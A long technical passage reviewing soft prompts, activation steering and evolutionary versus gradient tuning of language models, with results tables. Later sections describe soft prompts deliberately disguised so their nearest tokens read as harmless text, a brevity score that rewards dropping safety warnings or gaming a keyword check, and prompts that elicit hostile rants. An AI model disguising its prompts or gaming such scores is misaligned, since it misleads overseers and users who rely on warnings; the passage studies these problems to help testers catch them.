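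Yu and colleagues prove that text prompts of practical length can't make a fixed transformer give every possible set of answers to certain questions. They explain that this doesn't contradict the universality theorems, because those theorems use soft prompts or specially constructed transformers.

### Reproducing an internal edit from the input

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also change its behaviour from the inside. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer:

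h ← h + αv

Here *h* is the activation at some layer and position, *v* is the steering vector and α is its strength. A common way to get *v* is to run the model on examples with and without a behaviour, then subtract one average activation from the other. Within one attention layer, a soft prompt similarly pulls the output in a fixed direction. But steering can use any direction, and it doesn't take attention away from the text.

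Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested whether an input could have the same effect as such an edit. The target behaviour was answering English questions in German. Akar built *v* from German and English examples and added it at four layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. Akar then searched for a 20-token suffix to the question that brought the activations at those positions as close as possible to the edited ones.

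On 30 questions, with α = 2, the direct edit produced German answers 90% of the time, text suffixes 86.7%, and suffixes made of soft vectors 93.3%. The results differ by only one or two answers, so the three methods did about equally well. With α = 1, the soft suffixes reached 96.7% but the text ones only 53.3%, which suggests that vectors can match a target that tokens can't, or at least that a search finds the match more easily with vectors. Replacing the soft vectors with their nearest tokens produced no German answers, even though Akar chose the tokens by direction rather than straight-line distance.

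Position also mattered, since text placed before the question instead of after it reached only 60% with α = 2. Unlike a prefix, a suffix can attend to the question, and Petrov and colleagues note that their limits therefore don't necessarily apply to soft suffixes.

The experiment is a favourable case because the model can already switch languages, and a user could just ask it to. Starting the text search from "Please answer in German" made essentially no difference, and Akar doesn't report how well that request works by itself. The edit affected only the positions just before the answer, whereas activation steering often continues throughout generation.

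Each question had its own suffix. A single text suffix that Akar tuned on 20 questions worked on 90% of them but on only 73.3% of 30 new ones. All the searches, including those for text, used gradients, so the results prove that such inputs exist but not that an evolutionary search would find them.

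## When evolution is worth using instead of gradients

Akar could use gradients because Gemma is an open-weight model, and almost anyone else with a model's weights can do the same. Backpropagation provides far more information per run than a single score does, so evolution is worth using only if it has some other advantage. The advantages usually proposed are lower memory use, compatibility with inference-only software, the ability to optimize scores that have no gradient, parallel evaluation and private computation.

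### Memory and time

Sun and colleagues measured the resources each method used in 2022, running RoBERTa-Large on one graphics card. They stopped each method once its accuracy on the development examples had not improved for 1,000 steps. The first three columns of figures are for film reviews (SST-2) and the last three are for news topics.

| Method | Minutes | Server memory | Accuracy | Minutes | Server memory | Accuracy |
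|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBT | 10.1 | 3.0 GB | 89.4% | 21.0 | 4.6 GB | 82.6% |
| Prompt tuning with gradients | 15.9 | 5.3 GB | 72.6% | 30.2 | 7.7 GB | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 9.8 | 7.3 GB | 87.8% | 13.1 | 7.3 GB | 88.4% |

BBT took about a third less time than gradient prompt tuning and used about 40% less memory. But fine-tuning every weight was faster than either, and on news topics it was nearly six points more accurate than BBT. The memory saving also made little practical difference here, because the GPU had 24 GB.

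The memory saved by evolution matters more with larger models. *CBP-Tuning* reports that searching with CMA-ES on LLaMA-2-7B took 15.7 to 17.9 GB, depending on the task, while gradient prompt tuning took 21.5 to 33.5 GB. On some tasks, then, only the search would fit on a 24 GB card. The search took under two minutes per task, compared with more than ten for prompt tuning, but these times aren't directly comparable. Prompt tuning learned from a large training collection, while the search adjusted only 500 numbers using 16 examples, after gradient training on that same collection had already produced a prompt generator.

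Gradient methods can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, although this takes longer. Someone who is slightly short of memory may find that easier than changing the optimiser.

### Software built for inference

An evolutionary search only runs the model forward, so it can use any program that runs models quickly. When Sun and colleagues ran BBT on one such program, ONNX Runtime, the film-review search took 6.1 minutes instead of 10.1.

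The search can also use quantised weights, which store each number in fewer bits. In *ESSA*, Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) evolved a few thousand adapter values this way. With a 32-billion-parameter model, reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems only from 84.5% to 83.4%. Quantisation also let them test each candidate for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, while the gradient method used for comparison had to split the model across four.

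However, quantisation doesn't rule out gradients. QLoRA, a method from 2023, trains adapters by backpropagating through a frozen 4-bit model.

### Scores without a slope

A score with no gradient is a weak reason to choose evolution, since Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts with gradients on a right-or-wrong score. Most of the comparisons below use a similar method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which gives each answer in a group an advantage,

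A_i = (R_i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

where R_i is the answer's own score, and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable.

Evolution is a more natural fit than gradients when the goal is a varied collection of prompts, as in QD-LLM, because a candidate's value then depends on what the archive already contains.

### Running candidates in parallel

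The candidates in a generation don't depend on one another, so twenty machines can test twenty candidates at once. If the machines share their random seeds, each one can recreate any candidate by itself and needs to send back only a score.

On 128 GPUs, Korotyshova and colleagues' evolutionary method, ESSA, reached a target accuracy on maths problems 7.8 times sooner than GRPO applied to a LoRA adapter. Most of the speedup came from needing about a fifth as many steps. Each step was also about 1.5 times faster, taking 236 seconds instead of 361. But each ESSA step generated 32,768 answers and each GRPO step 4,096, so ESSA must have generated roughly 1.6 times as many answers in total.

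ESSA finished sooner partly because it kept the GPUs busier, with 256 answers per GPU at each step compared with 32 for GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues didn't try larger batches for GRPO, so we don't know how fast it could have been. Going from 16 to 128 GPUs made ESSA about ten times faster and GRPO 2.6 times faster, which implies that ESSA was only about twice as fast as GRPO with 16 GPUs.

Evolution sends less data between machines than gradient training does. This is an advantage when the alternative is training billions of weights, because their gradients are enormous, but it hardly matters for soft prompts. The gradient of a 51,200-number prompt is only about 205 KB.

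### Private computation

Suppose a hospital wants to adapt a company's model, but the hospital can't reveal its records and the company won't reveal its weights. Secure multi-party computation lets two servers run the model without either one seeing the data or the weights. It splits each number into two random-looking shares, one for each server. For example, 7 could be split into 412 and 595. Neither share reveals the number on its own, but they add up to 1,007, which is 7 modulo 1,000.

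The servers can add shared numbers easily, but operations such as softmax require many rounds of messages, and the backward pass adds many more of these operations. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) therefore runs only the forward pass under protection. The servers return their shares of the output to the data owner, who reassembles the output, computes the loss and runs CMA-ES on an ordinary computer.

For RoBERTa-Large and a 512-token input, one step of gradient prompt tuning took 882 seconds and 1,116 GB of network traffic. Without the backward pass, a step took 174 seconds and 205 GB, about a fifth as much of each. *SecP-Tuning* reports a larger speed-up, 16-fold, because it also replaces softmax attention with an approximation that takes less computation. That change isn't specific to evolution, and accuracy on Yelp reviews dropped from 91.5% to 85.2% with it.

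Tuning with privacy protection is the clearest case for evolution, but it is still slow. A complete run on film reviews took 8.8 hours even with both changes, compared with 86 hours for gradient prompt tuning and about ten minutes for BBT without privacy protection. The privacy guarantee also depends on the two servers following the protocol and not sharing information with each other.

### Counting model runs

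The cost of one generation is

candidates × test inputs × repeats = model runs

For Tcheng and Zhu, this was 24 × 2 × 5 = 240. Their longest searches lasted 256 generations, so each took 61,440 runs.

Suppose someone wants a soft prompt that makes a model's advice more cautious. The search tests 20 candidate prompts on 50 questions each and samples three answers per question, for a total of 3,000 answers per generation. Over 250 generations, the model writes 750,000 answers. At 200 tokens each, that is 150 million tokens, which would take a server that generates 5,000 tokens per second about 8.3 hours.

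Even this gives each candidate only a rough score. If half of a candidate's 150 answers pass, its pass rate has a standard error of about four percentage points (treating the answers as independent), so the search will often misrank two candidates whose true pass rates differ by one or two points. Halving the error would take three million answers in total.

The number of calls can understate how much compute a search needs. BBT was limited to 8,000 calls, but each call on film reviews included all 32 training examples, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. Each evaluation also took much less compute than generating a written answer, because the model only had to score the label words, and only once.

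### Which optimiser finds better prompts?

Among methods that use only scores, CMA-ES isn't clearly the best choice for prompts. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proposed a method called ZOSA that estimates gradients from score differences. It first takes a trial step uphill, where the loss is higher, and measures the gradient again there:

δ = ρĝ(p)/s

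p ← p − ηĝ(p + δ)/s′

Here ĝ is the estimated gradient, ρ sets the size of the trial step, and *s* and *s*′ are the standard deviations of the losses measured at the two points. The aim is to find a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the prompt raise the loss only slightly, in the hope that prompts there work better on new examples. With four random directions at each point, an update takes ten evaluations.

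Fu and colleagues tested it on six classification tasks with RoBERTa-Large, allowing 8,000 evaluations per method. In a 500-dimensional random subspace, these were the average scores:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 67.4 |
| MMES, another evolution strategy | 71.1 |
| CMA-ES | 71.8 |
| ZOSA | 73.3 |

The largest part of ZOSA's lead came from MRPC, where its score of 81.1 is again what a model would get by always answering "yes". Without that task, its lead over CMA-ES falls from 1.4 points to 0.9.

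CMA-ES may also have had worse settings. Fu and colleagues tuned ZOSA and three competitors with a grid search, but list no such search for CMA-ES. They also gave it 100 candidates per generation, so its budget covered only 80 generations, compared with 400 in BBT's original setup. Cai and colleagues found the opposite ordering when they tuned their own evolution strategy, so tuning may matter as much as the type of optimiser.

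More seriously, a search can make the model worse. In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, *CBP-Tuning* found that plain BBT raised accuracy by 9.0 points on yes/no questions (BoolQ) but lowered the average over four commonsense tasks by 6.0 points, so the other three tasks must have lost about 11 points each on average. CBP-Tuning's own search used just 300 calls in ten generations. If BBT was given the same number of calls, it had less than 4% of its usual 8,000, which would be very few for a 500-dimensional search. A user can guard against such losses by comparing the model with and without the prompt on separate examples and keeping the prompt only if it helps.

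*CBP-Tuning* also replaced CMA-ES with gradients in its final stage. On six sets of medical questions, CMA-ES averaged 28.9%, 5.7 points more than the gradient version's roughly 23%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so both methods were close to chance and the difference is weak evidence about which is better.

### CMA-ES and policy gradients on a robot

In robot experiments published in November 2026, Tcheng and Zhu made a more controlled comparison by running both CMA-ES and GRPO on the same adapters with the same goal. However, they tuned adapters in a vision-language-action model rather than prompts.

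With 256 trainable values, GRPO raised the carrying height by 65 mm on average, about half as much as CMA-ES (127 mm). But it did less damage to performance on the eight tasks outside training, where its success rate was 54%, compared with 24% for CMA-ES.

To compare them fairly, Tcheng and Zhu scaled each adapter down until the success rate on those eight tasks was 90%. The table gives the approximate height gain that remained after scaling.

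| Trainable values | CMA-ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 mm | 3 mm |
| 16 | 9 mm | 7 mm |
| 32 | 13 mm | 15 mm |
| 64 | 14 mm | 13 mm |
| 96 | 18 mm | 10 mm |
| 128 | 13 mm | 26 mm |
| 256 | 10 mm | 36 mm |
| 384 | 9 mm | 28 mm |

CMA-ES was competitive with GRPO with up to 96 values, but GRPO did at least twice as well with 128 or more. Tcheng and Zhu suggest that rankings of random variants become less informative as dimensions increase, whereas GRPO can identify which actions in an attempt helped. A soft prompt has tens of thousands of coordinates, though far fewer may matter.

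With 256 values, CMA-ES used 61,440 attempts and GRPO used 12,800. Across all the experiments, however, CMA-ES runs were faster, averaging 4.6 hours compared with 7.8 for GRPO, with two GPUs in each case. Each setting had only one training run, so the point where GRPO starts to outperform CMA-ES could easily shift in a repeat.

### Evolving the weights themselves

Evolution can also change the model instead of its input. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, evolved every weight of models with up to eight billion parameters. In each generation, they added random noise to all the weights to make 30 variants, scored each one, and updated the weights by

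θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n

where θ is the full set of weights, ε_n is the noise in variant *n*, Z_n is how many standard deviations its score is above the average, *N* is 30 and α is the learning rate. Unlike the ES in the earlier worked example, this one uses all the variants and the sizes of their scores.

In a test on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, evolution solved 66.8% of the puzzles with a seven-billion-parameter model. The better of two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO, solved 55.1%.

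Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolutionary code against a different implementation of GRPO. Two models appear in both studies, and these are their Countdown scores:

| Model | Evolution, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
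| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Evolution scored about the same on Llama in both studies, while GRPO's score more than doubled. This suggests much of evolution's original lead came from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons across both models and four tasks.

Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution damaged other abilities. As they trained the Qwen model on Countdown with evolution, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell to about 10% below its best. It kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off, whereas with GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights essentially unchanged. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with only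 one model and one test, but *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) also reports larger weight changes and more drift on unrelated tasks, according to Tcheng and Zhu.

Removing a soft prompt restores the original model exactly, so it can't cause lasting damage of this kind. While in use, the prompt can still make the model worse at other tasks.

ESSA makes a much smaller change to the weights. It first fine-tunes a LoRA adapter with gradients, then splits each of the adapter's matrices into directions and a strength for each direction. CMA-ES then evolves only the strengths, a few thousand numbers, while the directions stay fixed. ESSA scored 86.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 82.3% for GRPO on the adapter and 87.0% for GRPO on all the weights.

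ESSA's lead over GRPO on the adapter is less impressive than it looks, partly because ESSA generated 489,600 answers during training and GRPO 184,320. In a separate comparison with a smaller adapter and almost equal numbers of answers, ESSA scored 85.3% and GRPO 84.7%. Random search over the strengths scored 84.2%, higher than GRPO in the main comparison, so either the fine-tuned adapter made the search unusually easy or GRPO had poor settings. A plain evolution strategy scored 89.3%, so CMA-ES's main refinement, the covariance matrix, wasn't necessary.

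ESSA scored 55.5% on following detailed instructions, compared with 48.3% for GRPO on the adapter, but ESSA generated about 14 times as many answers. GRPO on all the weights reached 69.2%, so searching over so few parameters can rule out a large improvement.

EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead aims to make evolution practical across all the weights of very large models. Korotyshova and colleagues report that ESSA beat EGGROLL on Countdown and matched the method of Qiu and colleagues, while searching far fewer numbers. They developed ESSA, so the comparison isn't independent, and it covers only one puzzle.

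## Reading and checking an evolved prompt

An evolutionary search selects soft prompts only by their score, so nothing favours vectors that a person could interpret. Their effect depends on how every layer of the model processes them alongside the text. The score measures only the behaviour the search tested, so it can miss other effects of the prompt.

### Prompts that read as something else

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to look up the token nearest to each vector. Patel and colleagues found that these tokens don't reproduce the prompt's effect, and they may not describe it either. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, deliberately trained soft prompts that did one task while their nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text. They used gradients and minimised

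task loss + γ × (average squared distance from the embeddings of the chosen text)

with γ usually set to 0.01. The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and there were five classification tasks. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large text collection.

On average, the disguised prompts were about 1.4% less accurate than ordinary soft prompts of the same length. On four of the five tasks, the loss was 2% or less, and the nearest tokens had a word overlap of 94% or more with the chosen text. On the fifth, the loss was 2.3%. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens matched, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another sorted film reviews, although its tokens read as a line of computer code. Prompts whose tokens correctly described the task did no better; they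 were 1.6% less accurate on average than ordinary soft prompts.

This is possible because vectors with the same nearest token can affect the model very differently. The disguise was easier with larger models. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy by 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% with the largest.

The experiment shows that a deliberate search can find misleading prompts, but it does not show that an ordinary search tends to produce them. GPT-2 was also not trained to follow instructions, so the chosen text probably had little effect that the vectors needed to overcome. Misleading prompts might be harder to find for a chat model.

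Khashabi and colleagues worry that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applications and deliberately hide its bias against a minority group by presenting the prompt's nearest tokens as a harmless description. The nearest tokens of an evolved prompt can also mislead unintentionally. Black-Box Tuning starts from the embeddings of random vocabulary tokens, so if the search moves each vector only a short way, its nearest token will still be the random one it started from.

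Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), found that soft prompts lie in regions of embedding space away from natural language. Good soft prompts have also been found right next to ordinary text, but in that case a distance penalty kept the vectors close to it. In both cases the nearest token is a poor guide to what a vector does, because a vector close to a word can do something unrelated to it, and a vector far from every word has no close match.

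### Asking the model what its prompt means

Another approach is to give the model the soft prompt and ask what it means, but this can fail in a similar way. In the object-detection experiments described earlier, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that the model usually interpreted the soft vectors as the nearest text token, the blank space they had started from.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (April 2026) attributes such failures to the way people train soft prompts. Normally the vectors sit in front of the user's message with no grammatical role. The new method puts them inside a short frame, such as "Be ___." or "You should ___.", and changes the frame at random during training, so the vectors have to work as a phrase in every frame.

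The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and soft prompts of four vectors. Gradient training made the model's output with the soft prompt match its output under a known influence. Two of the three influences were text instructions, one to be concise and one to answer in Spanish. The third was a steering vector that made the model write like a brooding literary narrator.

With the usual placement, the model described the concise prompt as "Rewrite", among other things, and answered questions about the Spanish prompt in Spanish instead of explaining it. With frames, it answered "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish."

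The work also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into recognisable features, such as one that responds to text about brevity. The table shows how many of the features active under the original influence were also active with each soft prompt. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between the normal model and the target that the soft prompt removed.

| Target | Placement | Gap closed | Shared features |
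|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | In front | 97% | 5 of 532 |
| Be concise | In a frame | 99% | 36 of 532 |
| Answer in Spanish | In front | – | 10 of 210 |
| Answer in Spanish | In a frame | – | 27 of 210 |
| Literary narrator | In front | 76% | 21 of 3,579 |
| Literary narrator | In a frame | 66% | 73 of 3,579 |

Frames clearly helped, but even the framed prompts shared only 2% to 13% of the features. The narrator is the most important test, because ordinary text can already ask for brevity. The model's descriptions of the narrator prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits the style, but also the names of people who don't exist. A reader who didn't already know the target couldn't tell which description to trust. The experiments covered one small model and three targets, and all the prompts were trained with gradients. An evolutionary search could also score its candidates inside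 frames, but these experiments don't show whether that would make evolved prompts readable.

Testing each description can catch details the model made up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained ordinary soft prompts without frames and put them where the system message normally goes. They then asked the model to repeat its system message. Their method, SALVE, builds the answer sentence by sentence, tries each version as a real system message, and keeps the versions that make the model best at predicting the training data.

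In the main SALVE experiment, a model with a hidden instruction to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a soft prompt was trained to predict those numbers. SALVE's description named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. With these descriptions as prompts, the model gave that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instruction and 4% for no prompt.

The test doesn't remove every invented detail, so a description can fit the data well overall and still contain parts that mean nothing. For example, SALVE recovered a prompt from data chosen to encourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The prompt was about only paying compliments, but it then digressed into being judgmental about carbs.

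### What to test

A description of a soft prompt suggests which effects to look for, but only tests can confirm them. Each test should compare the model with and without the soft prompt.

An evolved prompt should at least be tested on inputs that the search didn't use, since a search can overfit a few examples. It also needs many tests, because a fault that affects 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 random tests. If the fault affects only a small group of people, as in the job-application example, random tests may include hardly any cases involving that group, so testers should add some.

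Tests should also cover behaviour that the score did not measure. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, trained soft prompts to make the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, better at predicting ordinary web text. Nordby found that this also made the model far more likely to behave questionably in general. In one test, the system message called for cruel and obscene replies, and the user asked for the worst thing about Goldman Sachs. The normal chat model wrote a new question, about the best things about General Electric, and answered that instead. With the soft prompt, the model ranted about Goldman Sachs executives.

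Long conversations need their own test, because a prompt's influence can fade or reinforce itself over many replies, just as it can within one long answer. Asking the same questions in the first turn and the thirtieth would show which happens.

A search that uses only plain questions also doesn't show how the model behaves when the evolved prompt conflicts with other instructions. If the prompt was evolved for brevity and a user asks for a full explanation, the model could follow either one. The developer has to decide which should take priority, then test the prompt with system messages, user requests and safety instructions that conflict with it.

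A soft prompt is specific to one version of one model. An update can change how the layers respond to the old vectors but leave the width of the embeddings unchanged, so the vectors still load without an error. Every test needs repeating after an update, and the search may too.

### How a brevity score can remove warnings

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose a search wants short, correct answers and uses the fitness

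1 if the main answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.01 for each word

A user asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a headache, and three candidate prompts produce these answers:

| Answer | Words | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, ibuprofen usually helps with a headache. Don't take it if you have a stomach ulcer, and ask a doctor first if you are pregnant. | 25 | 0.75 |
| Yes, unless you have a stomach ulcer. If pregnant, ask a doctor first. | 13 | 0.87 |
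| Yes, ibuprofen usually helps with a headache. | 7 | 0.93 |

The developer wanted the second answer, but the third scores higher because it drops both warnings. The same would happen on every question where the main answer is correct without its caveats, so the search would favour prompts that remove caveats. The average score would rise throughout the search, with no sign of a problem.

Subtracting 0.3 for each missing warning would lower the third answer's score to 0.33, and the second answer would then score highest. But the penalty covers only the warnings that someone thought to list. If the check just looks for the word "doctor", a prompt that makes the model end every answer with "ask a doctor" will pass it.

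Qiu and colleagues tested a length-only score, although they evolved a model's weights rather than a prompt. The score was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right. With some settings, models trained with GRPO, a gradient method, learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. The evolved models reached similar scores and showed no such behaviour.

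They suggest that evolution is less likely to settle on a trick because it rewards high scores across a range of slightly different models, whereas a trick may work for only one exact model. That is plausible for tricks that rely on nonsense symbols, but it offers little protection against missing warnings. If a prompt omits warnings, small variations of it probably will too, and they will all score well.

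### An evolved prompt for cultural values

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, evolved soft prompts to make a model's answers reflect the values of a given country. The model answered a standard survey, and a formula turned its answers into six scores for traits such as individualism. The loss was the average gap between these scores and the country's published ones.

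They used differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. For a soft prompt *x*, the basic step is

x + β(best − x) + β(a − b)

where "best" is the best prompt so far, *a* and *b* are two others from the population, and β sets the size of the change. The algorithm then mixes the result with *x*, coordinate by coordinate, and keeps it if it scores better. The main experiments used populations of seven prompts, each ten vectors long, and took about 24 hours per run on average.

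The gap shrank in 15 of 16 cases across four models and four countries. For the United States, one Llama model's gap fell from 21.94 to 2.86. The search used the same survey, so these are training scores. On a different survey, putting handwritten examples of the culture in the prompt gave a smaller error than the evolved prompts in nine of 16 cases. Three OpenAI models usually rated the answers with the evolved prompts as more culturally appropriate than the original answers.

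Masoud and colleagues also ran the search for China 15 times with different settings and had the judges compare the results with the original model. A judge score of 50 would mean that the two were equally good. Fourteen runs scored between 61.7 and 80. The other run had the lowest loss, 12.49, but a judge score of 10, so selecting a prompt by its fitness would have picked the one the judges rated worst.

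They suggest that the search settings made this run unstable. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because it counted uninterpretable survey answers as neutral. A prompt that damaged the model's ability to answer could therefore go unpenalized.

### Honesty, sycophancy and persona

No published study appears to have tested an evolved soft prompt on honesty, sycophancy or persona. The work on cultural values comes closest.

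In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reduce toxic output by adjusting input embeddings using only a toxicity score. They estimate a gradient, and because they adjust each input separately, the method doesn't produce a reusable prompt. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to move a model away from an unwanted persona, but it evolves readable text and uses gradients to pick the replacement tokens.

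Text alone can shift these traits, so a soft prompt is worth evolving only if it does better than text. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised honesty by an average of 11.7 percentage points and reduced sycophancy by 13.4.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at revising its answers for good reasons. A fitness score that counts how often the model keeps its answer when a user objects would reward stubbornness. The score would also need to include just as many cases in which the user is right and the model should change its answer.

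### Prompt length as a measure of access

Soft prompts can also help to find out what a model is capable of. Nordby proposes using the number of vectors needed to produce a behaviour as a measure of how accessible it is. If L(n) is the loss with the best soft prompt of *n* vectors and T is the loss that counts as success, the distance to the behaviour is

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

When no natural threshold exists, the measure is the length at which another vector stops helping:

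S = the smallest n for which L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the smallest improvement that matters. A behaviour that needs one vector is easy to trigger, perhaps even by accident. One that needs hundreds takes very precise conditions.

Nordby tested this on Pythia, a family of small open-weight models. The table gives the loss for each prompt length.

| Task and model size | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 | 16 | 64 |
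|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token (410M) | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a path on a grid (410M) | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves (160M) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repetition is very accessible, but the chess loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, and the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the extra vectors mostly improved surface features such as the notation, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the model has the underlying ability.

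In the pathfinding experiment, sixty-four vectors did worse than sixteen, probably because Nordby lacked the computing power to finish training the longer prompt. The measured length is therefore an upper limit on what the behaviour needs. If training fails with eight vectors but succeeds with sixteen, the behaviour needs at most sixteen, and a better eight-vector prompt may still exist. The number of vectors is also hard to compare between models, because larger models usually have wider vectors that can hold more information.

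### When a search finds nothing

Nordby trained these prompts with gradients, and the case for using them as a safety test depends on that. Nordby argues that it would be hard for the model to hide an ability from gradients, because it was trained with them.

An evolutionary search uses only scores. If a behaviour is so rare that no candidate ever produces it, every pass/fail score is zero and the scores can't guide the search. Scoring candidates by the probability the model assigns to a target text would help, if that probability is available. When the search is confined to a random subspace, as in Black-Box Tuning, the subspace may also contain no prompt that works.

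When a search finds a prompt that produces a behaviour, the result is equally convincing whether the search used gradients or only scores, because anyone with the model can run the prompt. Failing to find such a prompt is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, and weaker still if the search used only scores.

The hidden-animal experiment is an example, because the right prompt was known to exist. Hu, Koyejo and Potts compared SALVE with several methods, including OPRO, in which a language model proposes new text prompts based on the scores of earlier ones. OPRO's prompts never named the animal in 20 runs, and they predicted the data worse than no prompt at all, with a loss of 0.551 compared with 0.523. The original instruction had a loss of 0.410. Six gradient-based text searches never named the animal either.

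OPRO searches over wording, so its failure doesn't measure how well an evolution strategy would do with vectors. But the same kind of check would work for an evolution strategy. Before treating a failed search as evidence, an evaluator can run the same search, with the same budget, on a behaviour that some prompt is known to produce, and see whether it succeeds.
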